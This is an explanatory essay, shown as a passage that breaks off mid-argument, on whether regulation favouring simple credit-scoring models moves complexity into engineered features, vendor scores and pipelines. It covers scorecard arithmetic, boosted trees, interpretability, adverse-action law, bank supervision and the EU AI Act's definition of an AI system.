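# Do Rules Favouring Simple Credit Models Push Complexity into Features, Vendor Scores and Pipelines?

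## How a lender turns records into a decision, and what makes a model simple

Credit scoring uses records about a person or a business to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Lenders have used automated scoring systems for decades. Most of these systems use regression, a statistical method that gives each variable a weight and adds up the weighted variables. Later machine-learning methods often predict default better but are harder for people to follow.

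Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, explain why logistic regression is still the industry standard. Auditors know how to read it, and banks can monitor it one variable at a time. Because the score is a sum of separate effects, lenders can tell customers why they were refused. Regulators also want transparent models, and Bücker and colleagues think banks give up a meaningful amount of accuracy to satisfy them.

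All of this concerns the final model, the last statistical model in the chain, which combines its inputs into the score behind the decision. Many steps come before and after it. If a lender keeps the final model simple but feeds it the output of something complicated, the system as a whole may not be any easier to understand.

### One application, from records to notice

When someone applies online for a credit card, they enter their income and employment on the form. The lender then buys a file on them from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. According to *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a survey by the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, such a file typically holds repayment records, loan balances, bankruptcies and earlier credit inquiries. Some lenders add alternative data, meaning data from outside the traditional credit file,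 such as bank transactions or rent payments. The pipeline is everything from these raw records to the decision.

A fraud check or a fixed policy rule, such as one that excludes anybody with a recent bankruptcy, can stop an application before it is scored. Lenders have used machine learning to detect card fraud for decades, far longer than they have used it to judge creditworthiness. An application that passes these checks may go to one of several models. FinRegLab describes lenders that keep separate scorecards for people with thin credit files and for people with past defaults, so the same late payment can count for more or less depending on which scorecard the lender uses.

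Next the lender turns the records into features, the inputs to the final model. Some, like stated income, come straight from a record. Others are engineered, meaning a person or an algorithm computes them from raw data. For example, utilisation, the share of available credit that someone is using, is balances divided by limits. The number of engineered features can grow quickly. *Credit Scoring for Micro-Loans* (Dubina, Kang and Suh, 2019) describes how the micro-lender Balancehero worked from logs of activity in its phone app. The developers took an event such as a successful purchase, split it by week, weekday and hour, and computed means, maxima and minima. They ended up with about 1,800 features.

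The lender may also buy a vendor score, which a credit bureau or another outside firm calculates. The lender can use this score as a feature in the final model or apply a separate cutoff to it.

The final model then produces a score. Lenders usually translate it into an estimated probability of default and decide on that basis, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes. They refuse applicants on the wrong side of the cutoff, unless a policy rule or a member of staff overrides the refusal. Dubina and colleagues say the score is only one factor in the final decision, though often one of the most important. In many places, refused applicants have a legal right to an explanation. In the United States, lenders commonly give it as reason codes, which are short stated grounds such as "balances too high".

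### Logistic regression and the scorecard

Write $p$ for the probability that the applicant defaults and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the features. Logistic regression sets

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

or, rearranged,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of default. Each feature adds its own amount to the logarithm of those odds, whatever the other features' values are. Training means choosing the constant $b$ and the weights $w$ that best fit the record of past loans.

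A single weight per feature fits a straight line to the data, but default risk rarely follows one. Scorecard builders get round this by cutting each feature into ranges, called bins, and replacing the applicant's value with the bin's weight of evidence. To calculate it, they divide the share of all repayers who fall in the bin by the share of all defaulters who do, then take the natural logarithm. For example, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. In their training data, 13,999 people earned at least 9,900 a month, and 613 of them defaulted. This bin held 13.7 per cent of all repayers and 8.7 per cent of all defaulters, so its weight of evidence is ln(13.7/8.7), or about 0.45.

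*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (Szepannek, 2020) argues that bins are part of the model, not just a way of tidying the data, because a lender cannot score a new applicant without them.

What remains is to turn log-odds into points:

$$\text{score} = \text{offset} + \text{factor} \times \ln\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad \text{factor} = \frac{\text{points to double the odds}}{\ln 2}.$$

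The lender picks the scale. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, works through a common choice, in which 600 points stand for odds of 50 repayers to one defaulter and every 20 points double the odds. The factor is then 28.85 and the offset 487.12. A score of 620 means odds of 100 to one, and 580 means 25 to one. Because the log-odds are a sum, the score is a sum too. Each bin contributes $-\text{factor} \times w \times$ its weight of evidence, rounded to a whole number, and the constants go into a starting value or get spread over the features. (The minus sign is there because $p$ measures default while points count in the applicant's favour.)

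Here is how an invented applicant would fare on five lines of the scorecard that Poretschkin and Naeven binned by hand:

| Scorecard line | Applicant | Points | Best possible | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 70% | −15 | 26 | 41 |
| Payments 30–59 days late, last two years | 1 | −14 | 8 | 22 |
| Monthly income | 4,000 | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| Payments 60–89 days late, last two years | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
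| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The points total −22, which on these lines alone takes the applicant from a starting value of 600 to 578. If the cutoff were 590, the lender would refuse the application. The lender can then derive the reason codes almost mechanically. According to FinRegLab, the lender identifies the lines where the applicant scored low relative to the maximum, then ranks them by their contribution to the total score or by their distance from the mean. Ranked by contribution, the low lines here are credit use (−15 points), the late payment (−14) and income (−2). The effect of a change is just as easy to calculate. If the applicant had been using 20 per cent of their credit limits, they would have received 16 points for credit use instead of −15, and the 31 extra points would have multiplied the odds of repayment by about 2.9.

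Anyone who reads the points table can also spot a problem with the scorecard. An applicant who left the income field blank would have earned 2 points on that line, four more than this applicant, because borrowers with no recorded income defaulted less often than average in these data. Szepannek mentions that regulation may forbid giving a better score for withholding information.

### Gradient-boosted trees, and how modellers compare accuracy

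The main alternative to the scorecard is a model built from decision trees. A tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is utilisation above 60 per cent? is the oldest account under three years old?) that ends in a number. Gradient boosting starts with one small tree, fits a second to its errors, and keeps adding trees to correct the errors that remain, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Because which question comes next can depend on the answer to an earlier one, the effect of a feature can depend on the rest of the file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) contrasts this with a scorecard, which gives utilisation of 85 per cent the same weight of evidence in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments.

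The drawback is that the lender has no points table from which to read the reasons for a decision. It needs a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of the output produced after the model is built, and this involves choices. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov used the same model to compare one declined applicant, who had a recent serious delinquency and utilisation of 53 per cent, with two groups. The applicant's biggest problem was the delinquency when the comparison was with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit when it was with those passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar.

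Some banks accept that drawback. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 European banks that supervisors picked because they already used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used tree-based models. The paper warns against generalising from so few banks, and a sample chosen this way cannot show how common such models are among banks at large.

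An outsider also can't tell the two kinds of model apart by looking at the score. In *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025) trained boosted trees on about 117,000 loans and rescaled the output so that a score of 650 meant odds of roughly 4.7 to one and each additional 30 points doubled the odds. The scores ran from 503 to 850, a range much like that of a bureau score.

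Developers mostly compare models using AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so a model can score well and still overestimate every applicant's probability of default.

The differences in performance are often small. FinRegLab cites work by Fuster and colleagues on US mortgages, in which a random forest (another method that combines many trees) beat a plain logistic regression by 1.4 per cent in AUC, and one that allowed for curved relationships by 0.8 per cent. Small gains can still be worth money to a lender with a large loan book. The gap between Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards is even smaller. In the first, a decision-tree algorithm set the bins and an automatic procedure picked the features; in the second, the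 researchers did both by hand. The AUCs were 0.8517 and 0.8502. The gap was slightly larger in average precision, which puts more weight on finding the few people who default, at 0.3737 against 0.3602. However, the dataset had only ten features, far fewer than a lender would normally have, which left little for an algorithm to discover.

### What "simple" could mean

So far "simple" has meant little more than "a logistic regression on sensible inputs". Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people may mean quite different things when they call a model transparent, and named each meaning.

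Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. The scorecard above meets this standard because it requires only a few additions. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

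Decomposability means that each part of the model, including every input and weight, has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists for deep neural networks on a new problem.

A simple final model can still lack decomposability, which requires each input to be meaningful by itself. Lipton notes that this requirement disqualifies some models with highly engineered or anonymous features. For example, a logistic regression might have ten inputs, each of them one entry of an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise, say, a year of bank transactions. Anybody could multiply the ten inputs by their weights, and the final training step would be as well understood as ever. But no one could say what the fourth input stands for,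 so its weight would explain nothing, and a reason code that pointed to it would be useless to the applicant.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the senses as nested, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable. By that definition, the ten-input model is not even simulatable. Lipton's version is more useful for credit because it lets one say which property a model has and which it lacks. Dubina and colleagues, practitioners who cite Lipton, count reasonably constrained random forests among the models whose results a human could replicate, which seems too generous. They were stricter about decomposability, choosing features whose computation they could describe in plain language.

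A weight in a credit model can be hard to interpret even when its input is meaningful, because the weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Looking beyond the final model can change the answers again. In Poretschkin and Naeven's automated scorecard, the logistic regression can be trained reliably, but the tree algorithm that set the bins has no comparable guarantee because it chooses splits one at a time without checking every combination.

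### Complexity, displacement and concealment

Critics of simple-model rules tend to run together claims that need different evidence.

One can check whether a pipeline is complex by examining it. Poretschkin and Naeven grade the components of a system by how far data, rather than human design, shaped them, and give the whole system the grade of its highest-graded component. They write that their automated scorecard would get the wrong grade if it were judged by its logistic regression alone. Complexity in this sense need not be a fault. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation in Banking Practice*, argue that well-designed features reduce the need for complicated model structures, and give the debt-to-income ratio as an example of a feature that is more informative to a lender than the raw figures.

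Displacement means that a limit on the final model caused complexity to move to another part of the pipeline. Finding elaborate features next to a logistic regression does not establish this. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, so any developer who prefers linear models has a reason to build such features, with or without a rule. FinRegLab reports that lenders have used machine learning to find new variables for traditional underwriting models. Regulation could be the reason, but it could equally be old computer systems or staff who trust what they know. Separating these explanations requires a comparison, ideally of the same lender before and after a rule took effect, or of similar lenders when the rule applied to only some of them. If lenders free to use boosted trees build equally elaborate features, the rule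 is probably not the cause.

Concealment also requires intent, meaning that somebody chose the arrangement so that supervisors or applicants would not see how the decision was made. Evidence of intent would be internal documents, false statements to an examiner, or a design with no other plausible purpose. Sinay and colleagues give a business reason for rescaling a boosted-tree model's output to resemble a bureau score. Staff who set lending policy want a new score to match the odds of the old one, so that introducing it causes less disruption. A lender that wanted to pass off boosted trees as a scorecard could use exactly the same arithmetic, so the resemblance is poor evidence of intent.

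Displacement and concealment can also occur separately. A lender might respond to a rule by moving complexity into its features, but give its supervisor full documentation of them. A vendor might keep its formula secret to protect it from competitors, in a market where no rule limits how complex a final model can be.

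## What the law asks of a credit model

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring simple credit models, although the claim that regulation pushes complexity out of the final model assumes one. A lender in either place may refuse people credit based on the output of boosted trees, provided it meets the duties that apply. Those duties still make complexity more expensive, and they would affect a pipeline in different ways.

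Consumer law gives refused applicants a right to reasons, which are easier to produce from a scorecard. Bank supervisors want evidence that a complicated model performs well enough to justify its complexity. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, may define AI in a way that excludes logistic regression. A lender with a scorecard would then avoid duties that apply to a lender with boosted trees. Of these rules, such a definition is the most likely to encourage lenders to move complexity into features, vendor scores and pipelines, because it depends on the type of model. A right to reasons gives them less incentive to do so, because it covers whatever caused the refusal, anywhere in the pipeline.

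### The duty to explain a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the lender relied on a credit report. Under these laws, the adverse action notice a lender sends to an applicant must specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons for a refusal or a higher rate (FinRegLab, 2026). The same requirements apply when the lender uses a machine learning model.

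Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets lenders decide how to find those reasons. An opinion piece published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, quotes the rule's official interpretation, which does not require "any one method" for selecting reasons from a scoring system. The interpretation also sets no number of reasons and does not oblige the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It gives two example methods. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants.

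This freedom has limits. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and it isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. If a filter automatically refused the application, for instance because of a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor. So the duty already covers the rules applied before the final model, as well as the model itself.

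Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and tell the applicant that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has applied these requirements to machine learning. In circulars of 2022 and 2023, as Law360 recounted in 2024, the bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm does not change their obligation to send a compliant notice. The 2023 circular dealt with the practice of ticking the closest item on the bureau's sample form even when it isn't the real reason. That circular still stood in April 2026, although the bureau had withdrawn dozens of other guidance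 documents the year before. Its status matters little, because a circular only sets out the bureau's reading of the law. The duty itself comes from the statute and Regulation B, and would remain if the bureau withdrew both circulars.

The Federalist Society piece argues that a duty to give reasons does not push lenders towards simple models, because clear reasons depend on the inputs rather than on the kind of model. In its example, American Express cut a customer's credit limit because other people who had used their cards at the same shops had repaid badly. No choice of model would have made that reason more palatable, and a points table with a line for "shops visited" would have produced it as readily as a neural network.

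That argument is right about inputs, but the choice of model also matters. Boosted trees need a post-hoc explanation, and the main reason it gives can depend on the comparison group, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. Regulation B also permits more than one comparison group for a scorecard, so lenders using scorecards have some of this choice too. But a lender with boosted trees must also show that its explanation technique is faithful to the model, and FinRegLab describes lenders validating particular techniques for particular uses. This costs money, and a lender might reasonably decide that a small gain in AUC isn't worth it.

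The same duty discourages some kinds of displacement, such as feeding an embedding into a logistic regression, because the lender could not truthfully name the embedding's entries in a notice. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so it might satisfy the rule by listing "account stability" even if an algorithm built that feature from hundreds of transactions. Tracing such a reason back to the raw data is a separate technical problem.

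Colorado will soon require more. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), the amended version of the state's 2024 law on AI decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require banks to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. None of this requires a simple model. If "all the data" includes raw records, a bank that condensed a year of transactions into ten numbers would still have to show the transactions, so condensing them would not reduce what it had to disclose. The customer could then check the records for errors but would still not know how the model had used them.

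European data protection law imposes a similar requirement. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found the customer's finances too weak. The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

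The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation, case by case.

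A points table would help a company meet this standard, but only if the customer can understand the lines on it. The ruling requires an explanation of how a person's data led to the result, so a company could not satisfy it by explaining the final regression but not how it calculated the inputs. The ruling also binds the firm that produces a score. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

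### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011 two regulators issued guidance on model risk for American banks. It allowed complex models but treated complexity as a source of risk, which banks were to manage through documentation and independent validation. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, and the other federal banking agencies replaced that guidance. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded guidance from 1997 on how examiners should review credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve withdrew its own version of the 2011 text in a parallel letter.

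The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. KPMG, the accounting and advisory firm, notes that the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies' guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Since a "system" can be a whole pipeline, a bank that moved complexity into earlier steps would struggle to argue that an examiner should look only at its final regression. The definition leaves out deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. This exclusion probably applies to a handwritten rule that screens out applicants with recent bankruptcies,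 but a rule that an algorithm learned from past loans would count as a model if it was complex enough. According to KPMG, vendor models fall under the same principles as in-house ones, so buying a score does not take it outside the guidance.

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The OCC's framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 4 November. (The title is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted after a recent executive order.) The OCC names credit decisions among the uses of AI it has in mind, but a footnote leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic under the April guidance. An ordinary boosted-tree credit model therefore falls mainly under that guidance.

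Nothing in the OCC's framework favours simple techniques. The OCC suggests that banks classify risk by the consequences of a failure, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the framework creates no new expectations or requirements for banks. According to the firm, the OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain but notes that banks' legal obligations stay the same.

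Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance is too weak. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. In an earlier report, the group called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. The group's criticism of the framework is fair, because the framework imposes no obligations on banks. But applicants' right to reasons does not come from the OCC's guidance or depend on what examiners choose to emphasise.

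Parts of the same pipeline can fall under different documents. Suppose a bank has a language model read an applicant's transactions and pass a number to a logistic regression. The April guidance covers the regression, if it counts as complex, but not the language model, which falls under the November framework. An examiner reviewing the credit decision would have to combine the two documents, neither of which is binding.

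These changes also give researchers a way to test whether supervisory pressure on final models drove complexity into features at American banks. If it did, the banks should now have less reason to keep it there, and some should start moving it back into the final models. Banks replace credit models slowly, so eight months is too short for that to show.

The European Central Bank (ECB) asks for more from the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises directly. These banks need its permission to calculate capital requirements with IRB models, their own models of credit risk. As of June 2024, internal models accounted for about 60 per cent of the banks' risk-weighted credit exposures, the amounts from which capital requirements are calculated. The ECB's guide to internal models sets out how the ECB (2025) understands existing law and intends to apply it. The July 2025 revision added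 a section on machine learning, which the ECB says responds to banks' requests for clarification. In announcing the revision, the ECB (2025) wrote that machine learning models should be "adequately explainable" and that their performance should justify their complexity.

*Revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2025), a summary by the consulting firm Management Solutions, describes what this means in practice. The bank's validators must question whether the complexity is justified, check how far results depend on settings and on randomness in training, and test the model on data from outside the training sample and from other periods. If the bank uses explanation tools, it must assess them at least once a year. Auditors should examine machine learning models more closely and more often. The ECB updated the guide again in June 2026 and kept these expectations, according to Management Solutions'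 *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026).

Here a bank does have a reason to prefer a logistic regression. In the firm's paraphrase, the section covers highly complex, non-linear models that have many parameters and need a lot of data. An ordinary scorecard has none of these characteristics, so a bank that uses one avoids the extra validation. This benefit applies to lending as well as capital, because banks must also use the ratings from their IRB models in credit decisions.

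It seems a bank could keep only part of that saving by moving the machine learning upstream. Management Solutions reports that the ECB scales its expectations to a technique's complexity and role, and distinguishes modelling from data preparation. The ECB's expectations therefore still apply to machine learning that prepares features for a regression, though it may get a lighter review than the same technique would in the final model. Under the ECB's approach, a bank must also understand and validate a purchased score, and the score must not dominate the rating without input from the bank's own information.

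### The fight over logistic regression

A lender's duties under the AI Act depend on what kind of system it uses. The Act places heavy duties on certain uses of AI, including judging whether individuals are creditworthy, subject to some exemptions. These duties don't apply to a system that falls outside the Act's definition of an "AI system". The key criterion is whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, distinguishes such systems from simpler traditional software and from rules defined only by people.

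After EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the law in December 2023, seven trade associations, representing banks, finance companies and credit bureaus among others, issued a joint statement, the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring*. They argued that logistic regression and decision trees are rule-based and transparent and lack the dynamic learning of true AI, so the law's definition of AI should not cover them when lenders use them on their own.

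Calling a scorecard "rule-based" is a stretch, because although the finished scorecard applies fixed rules, an algorithm derived its weights from past loans. Still, the associations did not ask to exempt every system that uses regression. The European Parliament had drafted a recital warning that simpler techniques might leave legal gaps, "in particular when" combined with machine learning in hybrid systems. The associations wanted to add regression to the list of simpler techniques and insert the word "only". Under their wording, a regression fed by machine learning would still have raised the concern.

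The final Act did not settle whether logistic regression counts as an AI system, so the argument moved to the guidelines that the European Commission had to write on the definition. The news service MLex covered the dispute. Its article *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* described banks as trying to get logistic regression excluded so that they could escape the Act. On 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the guidelines were late because Commission departments disagreed about this method. The Commission published them the next day. They excluded logistic regression, as the financial sector had requested, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*.

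The passage that banks rely on is paragraph 42 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), and it is badly written. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". One can read this as excluding logistic regression itself. One can also read it as excluding only software that makes such methods run faster, and a credit scorecard does not make anything run faster. (Strictly speaking, logistic regression isn't an optimisation method either. It is a model, and an optimisation method finds its weights.)

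The examples that follow support the narrow reading. They concern machine learning that approximates parts of a weather simulation or helps a satellite allocate bandwidth, and none involves judging people. But the Commission then says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that long-established use may be a sign of this. These remarks make more sense if "those models" are regressions. Bertuzzi's reporting also suggests that the Commission meant to give the banks what they wanted.

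The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected the day after publication. It argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression remains within the Act whenever it helps to make decisions about people. Paragraph 45 distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computational performance from adjustments to its decision-making model, and ICCL put scoring people in the second category. This is the weakest part of its case, because paragraph 45 concerns automatic self-adjustment and a scorecard does not adjust itself between training runs.

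ICCL's other points are harder to answer. According to the Act's recital, an AI system goes beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling, and ICCL reads any one of these as enough. The Commission nonetheless writes that models which can infer stay within basic data processing. This also contradicts its own paragraph 46, which limits basic data processing to systems that involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of their life. A lender that fits weights to thousands of past loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", is doing what the Commission elsewhere describes as supervised learning.

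ICCL also called it bizarre to decide the question by how long people have used a method. It had the same complaint about paragraph 49, which excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The Commission's examples include predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. That paragraph would not help most lenders, because a scorecard that did no better than predicting the average default rate would be useless.

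The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so lenders cannot be sure the guidelines' interpretation will hold. In April 2026 the German banking and insurance industries, writing on behalf of around 2,500 companies, said they saw signs that the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, might be reconsidering. In their paper, the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), they asked the Commission to confirm that stand-alone regressions are outside the definition, since firms have planned their investments on that basis and already validate these models under banking rules.

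The paper also considers pipelines that end in a logistic regression. The committee accepts that such a system can be AI, and proposes to judge it by whether other components materially shape the "decision-shaping logic". A component does so, for example, if the way it generates features matters to the decision and is not fully determined by fixed, predefined rules. Components that only prepare data, and whose effect people can fully trace and reproduce, would not count.

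### What a boundary at the final model would reward

The reason even the industry concedes this point becomes clear with a little algebra. Suppose one lender trains boosted trees and uses them directly. Write $f(z)$ for the log-odds of default that the trees produce from an applicant's raw records $z$. A second lender trains the same trees but feeds their output into a logistic regression as its only feature:

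$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w\,f(z).$$

With $b = 0$ and $w = 1$, the two lenders assign every applicant the same probability of default. Training would give roughly these values if the trees' probabilities were already well calibrated. If a supervisor asked only whether the final model was a logistic regression, the Act would constrain the first lender but not the second, and the first could comply simply by adding one line of code to the end of its pipeline.

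The German committee's test would cover this example because the trees clearly shape the decision, but its wording is open to dispute in less clear cases. The committee particularly emphasises mechanisms that are "adaptive or not fully deterministic". Trained trees are neither, since they stay fixed until somebody retrains them and always give the same output for the same input. The lender could reproduce any result exactly, though no one could follow the calculation in the way Lipton's simulatability requires. Another criterion covers methods that use data to alter the weighting of variables and, taken literally, that includes training any logistic regression.

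Under paragraph 10 of the Commission's guidelines, the definition of an AI system covers both the building of a system and its use, and an element of the definition can be present in one phase but not the other. Paragraphs 29 to 31 link inference in particular to the building phase and the techniques developers use to derive the system. Whether the system keeps learning after deployment is not decisive. Under paragraph 61, the assessment should consider the system's specific architecture and functionality, which is hard to reconcile with looking only at its last component.

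Under this approach, the second lender gains nothing from its extra regression, because machine learning built the trees. The approach also covers machine learning that leaves little trace in the finished product. In Poretschkin and Naeven's automated scorecard, for example, a tree algorithm produced the bins but had no further part in scoring. An inspector could not tell from the points table alone that the algorithm had been used, but would find out by asking how the developers built the table.

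But the logistic regression is also trained during the building phase. If learning from data while building a system is enough to make it AI, then every scorecard with fitted weights is AI, and paragraph 42, as the banks read it, is wrong. If paragraph 42 is right on that reading, then learning in the building phase isn't always enough, and the Commission gives no principle for deciding when it is. It is hard to see why bins learned by an algorithm should make a system AI when learned weights do not. Long use does not settle the question, because automatic binning is not new either. A supervisor who wants to keep the exemption and still catch displaced complexity has to draw a line somewhere between automatic binning and a full set of boosted trees, and the guidelines do not help decide where.

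The guidelines also do not define where one system ends and the next begins. A lender that trains both the trees and the regression itself will find it hard to present them as separate systems, but one that buys a score from a vendor can accurately describe its own system as a stand-alone regression on a few stable inputs, one of which comes from the vendor. The vendor's model may well be an AI system itself, with duties that fall on the vendor. Whether the lender's regression is also part of an AI system depends on whether a supervisor treats the purchased score as data or as a component, and the definition allows either reading.

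## Why a limit on the final model need not simplify the whole system

The lender that attached a logistic regression to the end of its boosted trees was an extreme case, but lenders can do the same with any model and under almost any definition of a simple final model. A rule about the final model can therefore leave a lender free to make the decisions it was meant to prevent. Economists have used credit data to study the separate question of whether such a rule would be worth having if lenders could not get round it.

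### One input is enough

Let $x$ now stand for an applicant's raw records. A pipeline that scores the applicant in two stages computes

$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ turns the records into features and $g$ is the final model. Take any black box, meaning a model too complicated for a person to follow, and write $p(x)$ for the probability of default it gives. Let $h$ produce a single feature, the log-odds of that probability:

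$$h(x) = \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

A logistic regression turns log-odds back into a probability, so with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0 it returns $p(x)$ exactly, just as it did with the boosted trees. (The only requirement is that the black box never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.)

If the black box is overconfident, training will produce a weight below 1, which makes the extreme probabilities less extreme. But any positive weight keeps the applicants in the same order, so a lender that approves the best 70 per cent approves the same people as before.

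A stricter definition of a simple final model does not help much. A cap on the number of inputs fails because the black box's output can enter as a single input, and the cap would be harder on a lender whose scorecard uses twenty plain ratios. A requirement that risk rise steadily with each input fails because risk already does so with the black box's log-odds. The regulator could ban inputs that are themselves predictions of default. But if the black box is a set of boosted trees, its output is the sum of many small trees' outputs, and the lender could enter each of these as a separate feature with a weight of 1. Hardly any of these features would predict default well alone, but together they reproduce the black box. If the rule required a points table, the lender could group the black box's log-odds into bins 0.1 wide, and no applicant's odds would be off by more than about 10 per cent.

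So a rule on $g$ binds only if something also limits $h$. If $h$ may only copy values from the file, the rule binds tightly, and the effect of one value on the log-odds cannot depend on any other value. Each feature that the lender may build itself loosens the rule by an amount that depends on the feature.

In practice, something usually limits $h$, such as an American lender's duty to give reasons for refusing credit. The composition argument proves that a lender could satisfy a rule on final models without simplifying the whole system, but it is not evidence that lenders do this.

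### When a ban on complex models is worthwhile

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether a regulator should require lenders' models to be simple from end to end, even if it could close this gap. They treat regulation as a game between a lender, who builds the scoring function, and a regulator, whose goals for it are slightly different. The regulator might want smaller disparities between racial groups or more caution about a recession.

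In the version of the game that they solve, the regulator knows as much as the lender about the applicants and how often they repay. What it cannot do is take in a function with hundreds of inputs. It sees only a summary, which Blattner and colleagues call an explanation: the weights from a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. The regulator first announces what those weights must be. The lender then picks any function that satisfies the announcement. Its best response is to obey on the chosen variables and do as it likes with everything else, so its score is

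$$\hat f(x) = \beta_R \cdot x_S + r(x),$$

where $x_S$ are the variables in the explanation, $\beta_R$ the regulator's weights for them, and $r(x)$ the part of the lender's own preferred score that a regression on those variables does not pick up.

The alternative is to ban complex models and allow only linear functions of a few inputs. The regulator can then read the whole model and dictate every weight. This removes any conflict of interest, but the score can't use any information beyond those few inputs.

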